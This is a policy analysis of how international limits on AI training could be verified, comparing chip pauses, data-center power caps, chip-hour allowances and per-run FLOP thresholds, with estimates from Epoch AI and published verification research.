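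Some critics doubt that a halt to training would stop AI progress. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a model trained below a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP can reach frontier-level performance if its user applies more computation to each task, for example by letting it reason at length or sampling many answers. A pause on training-capable chips wouldn't restrict this extra computation and would probably encourage it.

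Inference chips can also help with training. Reinforcement learning uses ordinary inference to generate a model's attempts at a task, so a violator could do that work on permitted chips and update the weights on a smaller hidden cluster. This works only if the permitted chips can load the updated weights after each round. Chips with fixed weights can't, which is a strong argument for the hardwired version, although they could still produce synthetic data for training another model.

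Until the old chips are gone, inspectors have to verify that millions of chips capable of training are not being used for it. Fithian concedes that the tools for this are still in development and will probably take some time to become reliable. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes some candidates, such as repeating a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. She cautions against committing most technical and political effort to inference-only verification. The alternative is to verify that training stays within agreed limits, which is arguably harder but would let some training continue.

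Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday also acknowledge that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips, so the million unaccounted-for chips are a problem for this proposal too. They add that the companies that own today's best models could become monopolists, since nobody could train a competing model, and governments would have to regulate them.

They argue that cheating would still be hard, because training a model well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the violator would have to convince the world that those chips were doing something else. That is persuasive for the first years of a pause. They also say that the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient, and ten years looks optimistic. If the computation needed for a given result halved every nine months, as it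 did for image recognition from 2012 to 2021, it would fall about 10,000-fold in a decade. A hundred hidden H100s could then do in two weeks what a million H100s can do in two weeks today. Progress would probably be slower with frontier training stopped, but even at half that pace the same job would need only about 10,000 H100s after a decade.

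## Limiting data-center power

The main advantage of limiting data-center power is that undeclared chips still need electricity and cooling, so a site with tens of thousands of them is hard to hide. Inspectors can also apply a cap in megawatts without deciding how many H100s another company's chip is equivalent to. The main drawback is that newer chips do more computation per watt, so a fixed cap allows more computation every year.

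### Four things to cap

A cap on power could apply to a site's grid connection, installed capacity, IT power or annual energy use.

A data center's grid connection is the most power a utility has agreed to supply to it. This figure is easy to look up because it is in a contract, and the substation that delivers the power is visible in satellite images. But some data centers also generate their own electricity. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI found natural gas turbines as well as substations. A cap on grid connections would not limit power from the turbines, and it would encourage owners to build more of them.

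Installed capacity is the most power the whole facility can use, whatever the source. Inspectors can estimate it from transformers, cooling equipment and generators, even when the machines are idle. Backup generators are a less reliable guide than they used to be, because the largest AI sites increasingly have too few to cover their full load.

IT power, the part that reaches the computers, follows the number of chips more closely than total facility power does. Operators can meter it where the electricity enters the racks, but a rival would need access to the building or readings it could trust to verify the figure. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's catalog have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of total facility power. Unlike a cap on IT power, a cap on facility power rewards an owner for improving the cooling, because the power saved can run more chips.

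A cap on annual energy limits how much computation an owner can do in a year, but not how fast. The utility's meter, plus a meter on any generators at the site, measures the energy used. A facility that draws 100 MW all year uses 876 GWh. The example run from the first section, which draws 200 MW for 100 days, uses 480 GWh. A site capped at 100 MW would need 200 days for that run, while a site capped at 876 GWh a year could finish it in 100 days and have nearly half its allowance left.

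A treaty limit written only as "100 MW" could also refer to either peak or average power. AI data centers typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI, so an owner held to an average of 100 MW could build a site with a capacity of 125 to 170 MW. Installed capacity is the best choice for a treaty between rivals because each side can estimate it without the other's help, but IT power is better if inspectors are already inside the buildings.

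A treaty's drafters also have to define a site. Epoch AI treats buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data center, whether or not a network connects them. A treaty could use that rule, but a company or country could still easily avoid a cap on each site by building more sites. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* includes a design for a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. The cap should therefore apply to the total power of all of a company's or country's data centers.

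### From megawatts to H100-equivalents and back

To convert a facility's power into chips, an analyst divides it by the power that each chip needs, including its share of everything else in the building:

**chips = facility power ÷ (watts per chip × server overhead × IT overhead × peak PUE)**

The server overhead is the same factor as in the first section. The IT overhead covers equipment outside the servers, such as network switches, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14. Peak PUE is the facility's maximum power divided by its maximum IT power. It is usually a little higher than the average ratio used in the first section, because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

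With a server overhead of 1.82, an H100 needs 700 × 1.82 × 1.14, or about 1,450 watts of IT power. Facility power per H100 is then 1,740 watts with a peak PUE of 1.2 and 2,030 watts with 1.4. The first section's figure of 1.4 kW was lower because it used an average PUE and left out the equipment between servers. Epoch AI separately estimates facility power at 2.5 times the rated power of the AI chips, or 1,750 watts for an H100.

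How much computing a data center can do with a given amount of power depends more on the type of chip than on the cooling. The table below shows estimated computing capacity per unit of IT power at several sites. The current figures for Omaha and the projection for 2028 come from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, and the rest come from Epoch AI's main catalog.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
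|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Omaha (Google), September 2026 | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| Omaha (Google), projected for late 2028 | 395 MW | 904,000 | 2,290 |

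A site full of H100s would have about 690 per megawatt. New Carlisle has 26% more power than Abilene but 20% less computing capacity, so a limit in megawatts would count New Carlisle as the larger site. Two countries with equal power caps could also have very different amounts of computation. But these ratios of computing capacity to power aren't independent measurements, because Epoch AI doesn't know which chips are installed at most sites. It infers the type from what the owner was buying at the time and calculates the number from the site's power.

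The next table applies the conversion to one facility with a capacity of 100 MW.

| What the facility contains | IT power for AI | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H100s, peak PUE of 1.2 | 83 MW | 57,000 |
| H100s, peak PUE of 1.4 | 71 MW | 49,000 |
| H100s, peak PUE of 1.4, a fifth of IT power used for other computing | 57 MW | 39,000 |
| Chips as efficient as Abilene's, peak PUE of 1.2 | 83 MW | 103,000 |
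| Chips as efficient as Omaha's in 2028, peak PUE of 1.2 | 83 MW | 191,000 |

A data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents and a peak PUE of 1.2 needs about 174 MW with H100s, 97 MW with chips like Abilene's and 52 MW with those projected for Omaha. A drafter who starts from a ceiling on computing capacity should therefore calculate the cap in megawatts from the most efficient chips on the market. That cap would keep owners of older chips below the intended ceiling, but a higher one would let owners of new chips exceed it.

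A cap on AI power must either include or exclude ordinary servers, which run websites, storage and business software. Including them would restrict a lot of computing unrelated to AI. If the cap excluded them, an owner could declare 20 MW of ordinary servers and later replace them with AI chips, so an exclusion is workable only where inspectors can enter and check what the machines are.

### What outsiders can see

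Epoch AI has learned a lot about large data centers without spies or legal powers. It finds possible sites through news reports, company announcements and social media, then studies them using commercial satellite images and building permits. Modern AI data centers usually have large cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators and a substation, a visible combination that warehouses and most factories lack.

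Cooling equipment gives an estimate of power because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to relate the size and number of their fans to the heat they can remove. It then calculates:

**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At one building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. At Abilene, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. But misidentifying the cooling equipment can make an estimate badly wrong. The cooling-tower model once gave 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin that turned out to use air-cooled condensers.

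Epoch AI reckons that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is much better than the factor of three for its best estimates of training operations. Still, a government that used Epoch's method to estimate a rival's site at 130 MW couldn't be sure from that alone that the site exceeded a 100 MW cap.

The catalog covered about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 78%, far more than the 15% of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten reported from an earlier version. Most of the sites are in the United States, where permits are often online, but the method also works in other countries. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes an analysis of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest site.

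That largest site is Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, by both IT power and computing capacity. Its lead in power is recent. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still ranked New Carlisle first on November 6. The ranking also projects that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and satellites can follow the work from the time the land is first cleared. A country that built a new site to exceed a high power cap would therefore have trouble hiding it until it was finished.

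Smaller data centers are harder to find. Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) tested automatic recognition of data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier recognized every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to establish a precise detection limit, and intelligence agencies may do better. The success of a nationwide search would also depend on how often the classifier mistook ordinary buildings for data centers.

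Cooling equipment gives a physical reason to expect a limit somewhere near 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the large cooling towers and water-cooled plants that distinguish a big data center are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. A 1 MW data center can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket.

Electricity records can also reveal a data center, because it draws a large, steady load, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimated with 70% confidence that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Pilz and Heim thought this was probably too low, since it misses some corporate and Chinese sites. Construction since 2023 must also have raised the number. But many other customers can have similar loads, including aluminum smelters, chip factories,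 paper mills, chemical plants and bitcoin mines. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 bitcoin mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of over 10 GW. Electricity records therefore produce a list of places to investigate. A government could compile such a list for its own territory, but its rivals would have to trust the records it gave them.

Thermal images may help inspectors tell whether a data center is running. In December 2025, SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images taken from orbit, published one of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas, and claimed that it revealed activity in the cooling systems and substations. But the image doesn't show what the computers were calculating, and the company in Rockdale was mining bitcoin.

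All of these methods work less well against an owner who is trying to hide a site, even one well above 10 MW. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers. They add that developers will increasingly be able to train one model across many sites, none of which has to be large enough to stand out. Detecting power use is most valuable as a check on the chip register.

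### The same megawatts do more each year

From 2019 to 2025, the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year and their power needs grew 2.0-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Their performance per watt therefore grew 1.25-fold a year. At that rate, an owner who kept replacing the chips at a 100 MW site with new ones would have three times the computing capacity after five years, without exceeding a 100 MW cap.

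The true rate is probably higher. When the researchers measured performance per watt directly, they found that it grew 1.34-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43). Nearly all of the gain came from new chips, since cooling was already so efficient that it had little room to improve. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports 1.4-fold annual growth for the chips themselves. According to Epoch AI, the record computing capacity of the largest sites has doubled every seven months since 2024, and their record power every ten. This implies that computation per watt has grown about 1.43-fold a year.

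| Yearly growth in computation per watt | Capacity under a fixed cap after 3 years | After 5 years | Cap in year 5 that would hold capacity constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 2.0 times | 3.1 times | 33 MW |
| 1.34-fold | 2.4 times | 4.3 times | 23 MW |
| 1.4-fold | 2.7 times | 5.4 times | 19 MW |

The parties would have to lower a 100 MW cap by 20 to 29% every year to keep computing capacity constant. A company that couldn't afford the newest chips would have to switch off part of its site each year. Better algorithms would also let developers do more under the same cap.

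Efficiency also improves unevenly. If Google's Omaha site develops as Epoch AI projects, its computation per megawatt will grow 2.7-fold in two years as newer TPUs arrive, faster than any rate in the table. Yearly reductions in the power limit based on an average rate would be too lenient just after a major new chip arrives and too strict just before.

More efficient chips also make small hidden sites more dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would take about four years to complete the example run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If efficiency grows 1.4-fold a year for five years, a 10 MW site could hold about 54,000 H100-equivalents and finish the run in nine months. Satellites that find every site above 10 MW but none below it would then miss sites that could complete the run in under a year.

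### Running chips slowly to save power

An owner can get more computation from each watt without buying a newer type of chip, by running existing ones below full power. The circuits in a chip use energy each time they switch, and the energy per switch grows with the square of the voltage. Faster clock speeds need higher voltages. Roughly:

**chip power = fixed power + constant × voltage² × clock speed**

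If the voltage has to rise in proportion to the clock speed, the last term grows with the cube of the speed. Suppose 200 of an H100's 700 watts are fixed and the other 500 follow this rule. At 80% of full speed, the variable part falls to 500 × 0.8³, or 256 watts, and the chip draws 456 watts in all. It does 80% of the work with 65% of the power, so it performs 23% more operations per watt.

The gain for the whole building would be smaller. AI chips account for about 40% of a data center's power, according to Epoch AI, and much of the other equipment has to keep running. If that other equipment drew as much power as before, slowing the chips in this example would reduce the facility's operations per watt. If its draw fell in proportion to the chips', the owner would get the full 23% gain. The real result would lie in between, because slower chips need less cooling but still need their servers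 and switches.

Owners have little reason to run their chips slowly when chips are the expensive part of a data center. Epoch AI estimates that computing hardware makes up about two thirds of the cost of an AI data center. But under a strict power cap, power would be the scarce resource, and an owner could install more chips and run them all slowly. Capping the combined rated power of the installed chips, instead of the measured power draw, would prevent this, but inspectors would then have to count the chips.

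### Grid pauses, moratoria and disclosure

Governments acted on data-center power in 2026 for reasons other than restraining dangerous AI. In August, Texas paused approvals for connecting data centers to the grid. Such a pause can give a grid operator time to decide how much new demand it can serve. It would be a weak limit on AI, because sites already connected can keep running and replace their chips, and developers can generate their own power or build in another state.

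Proposed moratoria on new data centers would go further than a pause on grid connections, since they would also stop construction. People who object to data centers mostly worry about electricity bills, water, noise and land use, so a moratorium usually covers sites for ordinary cloud computing as well as sites for training AI. A nationwide moratorium would slow AI more than a pause on grid connections, because companies couldn't keep adding gigawatt sites. But it wouldn't restrict existing data centers. At the efficiency projected for 2028, Google could fit about 540,000 H100-equivalents into the present 237 MW at Omaha, up from 199,000, without a new building.

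In November, Malaysia's trade minister said that the country's data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. At about the same time, the United States named Malaysia among five countries with a higher risk of chips being diverted. The requirement would not limit chips or power, but it would be more useful to an AI inspectorate than the Texas pause, because officials could compare the reported imports with the reported power use.

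Suppose a company reports importing 10,000 H100s for one site. The chips would need about 14.5 MW of IT power at full load, and perhaps 9 to 12 MW on average. If the site drew only 3 MW for months, officials would have reason to ask whether the chips were there. If it drew 25 MW, they could ask what else was running. Officials couldn't detect a few hundred missing chips this way, because the power used by cooling and other computing is uncertain, but they could tell if most of the shipment were missing.

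## Limiting chip-hours

An allowance of chip-hours, such as 200 million H100-hours a quarter, limits how much a developer computes over a period, while caps on power and on the stock of chips limit how fast it can compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes usage quotas among the rules an international regime could set. A chip-hour quota covers everything the chips do, including small experiments, failed runs and the generation of synthetic data, most of which a limit on individual training runs leaves out.

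An allowance doesn't control when a developer uses its chip-hours. With a million H100s, a developer could use 200 million chip-hours in just over eight days. A run that spans two quarters can also use two allowances. The example run from the first section, at 350 million chip-hours, is too large for one quarter's allowance but would fit within two.

The parties have to decide whether to give allowances to developers or to countries. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Allowances for a few leading developers would therefore leave out a lot of hardware, and those developers could pay other companies to run experiments for them. A national allowance would also cover those companies if they worked in the same country.

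A limit on raw chip-hours would also favor developers with the newest chips. A developer that switched from H100s to B300s could do 2.5 times as much 16-bit computation in the same number of hours, so an allowance should be measured in H100-hours.

### How developers divide their computing

Final training runs use a small part of a developer's chip-hours. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models took 9.6% of its 2024 spending on R&D compute. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

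These are shares of spending. They are probably closer to shares of chip-hours than to shares of FLOP, because companies usually rent chips by the hour, and Denain and Wu expect experiments to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

Serving users takes much of the remaining capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI also cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, and estimates from the company's reported profit margin that it spent another $2.7 billion on inference.

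If final runs still took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2025, they took about a twentieth of its total. A developer in that position could lose half its chip-hours without shrinking its final runs, by doing fewer experiments or serving fewer customers. It could also put all its remaining hours into one run ten times as large as its previous final runs combined. A chip-hour allowance therefore limits a developer's total activity much more tightly than it limits the size of a single model.

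The same allowance of chip-hours might also let a follower make more progress than a leader, because followers can learn from the leader's work and skip some experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% if Denain and Wu leave out its video models. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

### The balance sheet

To check an allowance, inspectors can calculate how many chip-hours a site could have used, then subtract every use they can confirm:

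**unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − idle time − verified inference − verified training**

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) calls this approach compute accounting. A site with 100,000 H100s has a capacity of 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. If inspectors can explain all but 5% of that, 10.8 million chip-hours remain unexplained.

| Entry | Chip-hours | Share |
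|---|---|---|
| Capacity (100,000 chips × 2,160 hours) | 216.0 million | 100% |
| Idle time | 32.4 million | 15% |
| Verified inference | 108.0 million | 50% |
| Declared training and experiments, verified | 64.8 million | 30% |
| Unexplained | 10.8 million | 5% |

The unexplained chip-hours equal 5,000 chips running for the whole 90 days. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilization, those chips could perform 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That exceeds the 10²⁵ FLOP that Al Ramiah and colleagues give as an example of a proposed ceiling, and is more than 15 times a stricter limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

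So a 5% remainder at a site this large should lead to an inspection. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors would have to get the remainder below 6.9 million chip-hours, or 3.2% of capacity. For 10²⁴ FLOP, the remainder would have to be below 0.32%, or about 320 chips running for 90 days. Baker and colleagues design their methods to catch the use of thousands of chips over several months, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could easily be too small for them to detect.

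The tolerable percentage is even lower for a whole country. For the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to China, 10²⁵ FLOP is less than 0.3% of 90 days' capacity. A violator could also save a half-trained model and continue the next quarter. The parties should therefore set the inspection trigger as a number of H100-hours, totaled across all of a country's sites and over several quarters.

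Each entry in the table can also hide a violation. For example, an owner who reports chips as idle could have taken them away and left something else in the racks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment alleging that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro shipped servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial numbers. The test calculations that inspectors use to check a chip register would also expose such replicas.

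Training has a different problem. A developer could claim that a run took longer than it really did and use the extra hours for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors calculate how long the declared work should have taken:

**chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilization)**

The result depends heavily on the assumed utilization. If the training in the table really ran at 40% and inspectors assume 50%, they will credit the developer with only 51.8 million chip-hours, and the unexplained remainder will rise from 10.8 to 23.8 million even though the developer did nothing wrong. If inspectors assume 40% but the developer secretly achieves 50%, it can hide 13 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues would assume a high but achievable utilization and give technical help to developers that fall short of it.

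Inference is harder to credit this way because its utilization varies so much. Baker and colleagues report utilization from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software.

### What inspectors can use today

Cloud providers already record chip-hours because they charge for them. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors review these bills, along with logs of which chips each customer used. The provider would multiply each customer's chip-hours by the chips' peak speed and utilization, check the total against its billing records and report the results twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald think regulators could introduce such audits in about a year. They rate the audits as moderately effective, since a provider could falsify its records and a customer could split its work among several providers. Providers would have to share information to detect split work, as banks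 do to detect fraud.

Billing records would be especially useful for auditing OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips, according to Epoch AI. Another company issues the bills, so an AI developer would usually need that company's help to report a false total. Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips, and an auditor would have to rely more on the companies' internal logs for those.

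China already collects some of the data for the capacity entry. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), operators report their capacity every quarter, converted into peak 32-bit speed. Inspectors visit at least a tenth of the machine rooms, and provincial authorities check electricity and traffic meters.

 The reports cover how much hardware exists, not what it does, and a rival would need its own reasons to trust them.

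Ordinary electricity meters can help check how long chips sit idle. Baker and colleagues suggest metering the power supply of each server, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to reveal interference. The meters would show when a server was working, but not what it was working on. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews also need no new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose loyal people to help it cheat.

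### What is still research

Much of the work on confirming what chips did goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposed the saved snapshots described in the first section. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample, because a large run leaves snapshots on many chips. If a hidden run took 5% of a site's chip-hours, 59 snapshots from randomly chosen chips and times would have a 95% chance of including at least one from that run. If it took 0.32%, inspectors would need about 930 for the same chance. This assumes that the owner can't forge or delete the snapshots, but no chip yet has monitoring software secure enough to prevent that.

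Inspectors could also re-run part of the declared work and compare the results. This would require a computing facility that both rivals trust not to leak models or data, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". A match would show that the developer did the declared work, but inspectors would still need the balance sheet to tell whether the developer had time to do anything else.

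Some researchers are trying to identify a chip's work from its power use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. Training stood out mainly because updating the model's weights causes a brief dip in power.

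They then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28 to 69%. A detector built without examples of the disguise being tested caught at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises and 48 to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. These are good results, but they come from a single chip and fairly small models, and a government would have more time to develop disguises.

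Software can instead read the chip's own sensors, as in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). This needs no extra equipment, but the chip's owner controls the software and could replay readings from permitted work.

False alarms could also be a problem. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares a chip's current with recordings of declared work. When the researchers left out recordings of the stage in which a model reads its prompt, the check flagged all the lawful work from that stage. It also couldn't fully separate one hidden job from declared inference. Work on whole data centers is at an earlier stage, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests its detector on simulated power readings.

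Power is even less reliable for measuring the amount of computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the owner controls. In the paper's worst case, a power reading from Nvidia A100s couldn't rule out hidden work larger than the machine's whole capacity in the declared format. Re-running the declared work and adding other restrictions reduced the possible hidden work to 5.9% of capacity. If the same percentage applied to the 100,000-chip site, about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP could still be hidden.

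*Article VII* of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would address these gaps by requiring owners to switch off any AI hardware whose use inspectors can't verify well enough. That would be safe, but it could shut down a large part of the industry if it took effect before the verification tools were ready.

### When training consists mostly of inference

Even a perfect classifier would be hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because most of the work is generating attempts, which is ordinary inference. For the 32-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* (2025), 20 servers generated attempts and eight updated the model. Those eight spent three quarters of their time waiting for data. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that generating attempts took 84 to 91% of the time in reinforcement learning, and over 95% when the model could write longer responses. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement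 Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) measured only 49 to 58%, partly because its responses were shorter.

A chip that only generates attempts during reinforcement learning never performs the weight update that Gargiulo and Kulp's detector checks for, so the detector would label its work as inference, which is technically correct. But if a quarter of the "verified inference" in the table were part of reinforcement learning, the table would be counting 27 million chip-hours of training as inference, two and a half times the unexplained remainder.

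Inspectors could instead compare the number of tokens a site generates with the number that customers paid for, and treat the difference as possible training. This would work for a company that mainly sells access to its models, but not for one whose own staff and AI agents use them heavily. A developer might also train on answers it had already sold, which the comparison would miss.

Network traffic can also help distinguish reinforcement learning from serving customers. In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate attempts must repeatedly receive new weights, which are much larger files than a customer's question and answer usually are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes groups of, say, 128 chips with fast internal links but a very slow connection to the outside. At 10 megabytes per second, sending a 70 GB model to such a group would take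 nearly two hours. Developers could probably find ways to send smaller updates, so the restriction might slow reinforcement learning without preventing it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction could stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as developers gain more from fine-tuning and from extra computation at inference.

If the parties set one allowance for all uses, inspectors would only have to count active chip-hours, which they can nearly do with today's meters and bills. But a low allowance would restrict ordinary services as well as research, and a high one would let a developer expand its training by serving fewer customers. If OpenAI had been held to its 2025 total, it could have roughly doubled its R&D computing by shutting down its products.

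## Limiting the operations in one training run

A developer with an allowance of chip-hours can use most of it to train one very large model. A limit on the operations in a training run restricts the size of that model directly, regardless of how many chips the developer uses or how long the run takes. The drafters don't have to guess how long a run might last, but they must decide how to count its operations and which work to include.

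### Counting the same run twice

The first section gave two formulas for training FLOP, one based on the model's design and one based on the hardware. Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 language model, to try both.

The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The count from the design is:

**6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

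This leaves out some arithmetic in the attention layers, which grows with the length of the texts. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), prepared for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, gives a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵ operations for the same model, so the omission hardly matters here. It would matter more for a model trained mostly on very long texts.

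For the hardware count, Meta's model card gives 30.84 million H100-hours, and its technical report gives a utilization of 41% on 16,384 chips. An H100's 16-bit peak is 989 trillion operations per second, so the result is:

**30.84 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.41 = 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

That is nearly a fifth more than the first count. The chip-hours probably include some work that the simple formula omits, and some time lost to failures. An outsider who knew the chip-hours but not the utilization would make a less accurate estimate, getting 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations if they assumed 30% utilization and 5.5 × 10²⁵ if they assumed 50%.

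The gap is often larger. Erben and colleagues compared the two counts for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They would have developers report both counts and let the regulator use the geometric mean, which for Llama is 4.1 × 10²⁵. (They write "harmonic mean" in their annex, but the two means are almost the same when the gap is this small.) Averaging is reasonable for a threshold that only triggers paperwork. But a treaty that sets a ceiling should use the higher count instead of the average, because a developer that halved one of its estimates would lower the average by 29%.

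For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should include only the parameters that are active for each token, because each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters gives the correct count of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all the parameters gives 6 × 10²⁵, which is about eighteen times too high.

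The hardware count can also be wrong, because an analyst who assumes 8-bit arithmetic for a 16-bit run will double the estimate. When jobs in different formats share the same chips, Erben and colleagues would assume the shortest format, which tends to overestimate the count.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method, as long as the developer believes its estimate is within 30% of the true figure. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a run that used 1.04 × 10²⁵. The estimate can also depend heavily on the assumed utilization. In one of the guidelines' examples, an image model took 200,000 hours to train on A100s. At an assumed utilization of 50%, its total is about 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. At 30%, the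 total would be 6.5 × 10²² FLOP.

### Thresholds in law

Several laws use training FLOP, but none of the thresholds below forbids a run. Crossing one gives the developer extra duties.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
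| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Report to the federal government | Issued in 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Training Llama 3.1 405B took more operations than the European threshold and fewer than the American ones. The example run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP exceeds all of them.

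The European threshold is only a presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones despite the computation used to train it, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold. These corrections make an imprecise threshold tolerable. A treaty that banned runs above a threshold would need its own procedure for exceptions, or would have to accept that the threshold misclassifies some models.

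New York's legislators at first wanted a second test, based on cost. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that their bill included a dollar threshold and California's didn't. The version that passed in June 2025 applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computation, and later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. Erben and colleagues think cost thresholds are feasible but harder to maintain, because computation gets cheaper every year and nobody has settled whether to count salaries and experiments in the cost of a model.

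The laws also differ in what they count as an operation. California counts "integer or floating-point operations", as the 2023 order did, while the EU's act mentions only floating-point operations. Under a literal reading of the act, a model trained with integer arithmetic could stay under the European threshold at any size. Drafters should use California's wording and be wary of discounts for unusual arithmetic. Erben and colleagues suggest that for models with 1-bit weights, which replace most multiplications with additions, the 6 in the formula might fall to 0.16. But they derive that figure from energy savings, and the additions are still operations.

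### What belongs to the run

The count also depends on where the run begins and ends. Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1 405B generate 10 trillion tokens, uses a program to select the best trillion, and trains a 70-billion-parameter model on those. Training the smaller model takes 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, generating the text takes 8.1 × 10²⁴, and Meta had already used 3.8 × 10²⁵ to train Llama.

The new model is at 4% of the EU threshold if only the first figure counts, at 85% if the writing counts too, and at more than four times the threshold if Llama's training also counts.

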